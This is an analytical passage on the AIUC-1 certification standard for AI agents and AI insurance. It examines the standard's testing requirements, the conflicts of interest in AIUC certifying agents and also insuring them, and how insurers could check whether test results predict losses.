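AIUC launched its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. Of the four standards that Trout and colleagues compare, only AIUC-1 requires set scores in technical tests for certification. The others require or recommend testing without setting a pass mark. For hallucinations, AIUC-1 calls for filters that check answers against sources and outside tests of the result. The international standard ISO 42001 doesn't mention hallucinations. Trout and colleagues disclose their ties to AIUC and list the standard's disadvantages, including a heavier burden on companies.

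In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Zeltser describes more than 50 controls, an annual audit and quarterly technical retests. The audit firm LRQA says there are thousands of adversarial simulations each quarter. On paper, this largely answers the complaint about annual questionnaires, but an insurer still needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use.

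Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. A buyer therefore has to check that the certificate covers the version it uses. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors who want repeat business may be lenient.

A larger concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025), "It’s not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it’s independent bodies." AIUC is independent of the companies whose agents it tests, but not of the decision to sell them insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group with its own AI standard, AIUC staff also look for gaps in a customer's controls and help to close them before certification. This may prevent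 losses, but it also means AIUC certifies systems it has helped to improve.

Zeltser compares the arrangement with the credit ratings that bond issuers paid for before 2008. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents failed. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC bears. Kvist says in the announcement by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs that "leading insurers" are offering the cover, which suggests that those insurers bear at least part of the loss. Even a large stake would not guarantee good judgement, since AIG and several banks lost their own money on mortgage securities.

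The announcement would fail the first of the six checks. It gives no failure rate, system version, price or limit, though the insurer has presumably seen more. Another company considering the same agents should ask for those details and the results of the latest quarterly retest.

People in this field also have overlapping roles. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (2025), Trout, Dattani and Kvist disclose that Dattani, a co-founder of AIUC, sits on the board of the evaluator METR and used to be its chief operating officer. An insurer therefore shouldn't treat an AIUC certificate and a METR assessment as fully independent, although the overlap doesn't show that either organisation's work is biased. Trout did the research for the article before joining AIUC, which didn't pay for it.

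Other companies are combining safety services with insurance. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, has raised $10 million and plans to monitor customers' agents, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Blocking a bad action, such as a duplicate payment, is more useful than pricing the risk of it. But an insurer that also monitors the agent may have a reason to interpret its logs in its own favour, so the customer should keep a copy of them.

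Claims records could show whether certification test results predict losses. An insurer with 200 certified agents could rank them by their test results before the policies began, then compare their ordinary losses per task a year later. If agents with better results had clearly lower losses among companies doing similar work, the insurer would have good grounds for a discount. If they didn't, the insurer should stop using the results to set prices, even if the certificate still helped vendors win customers.
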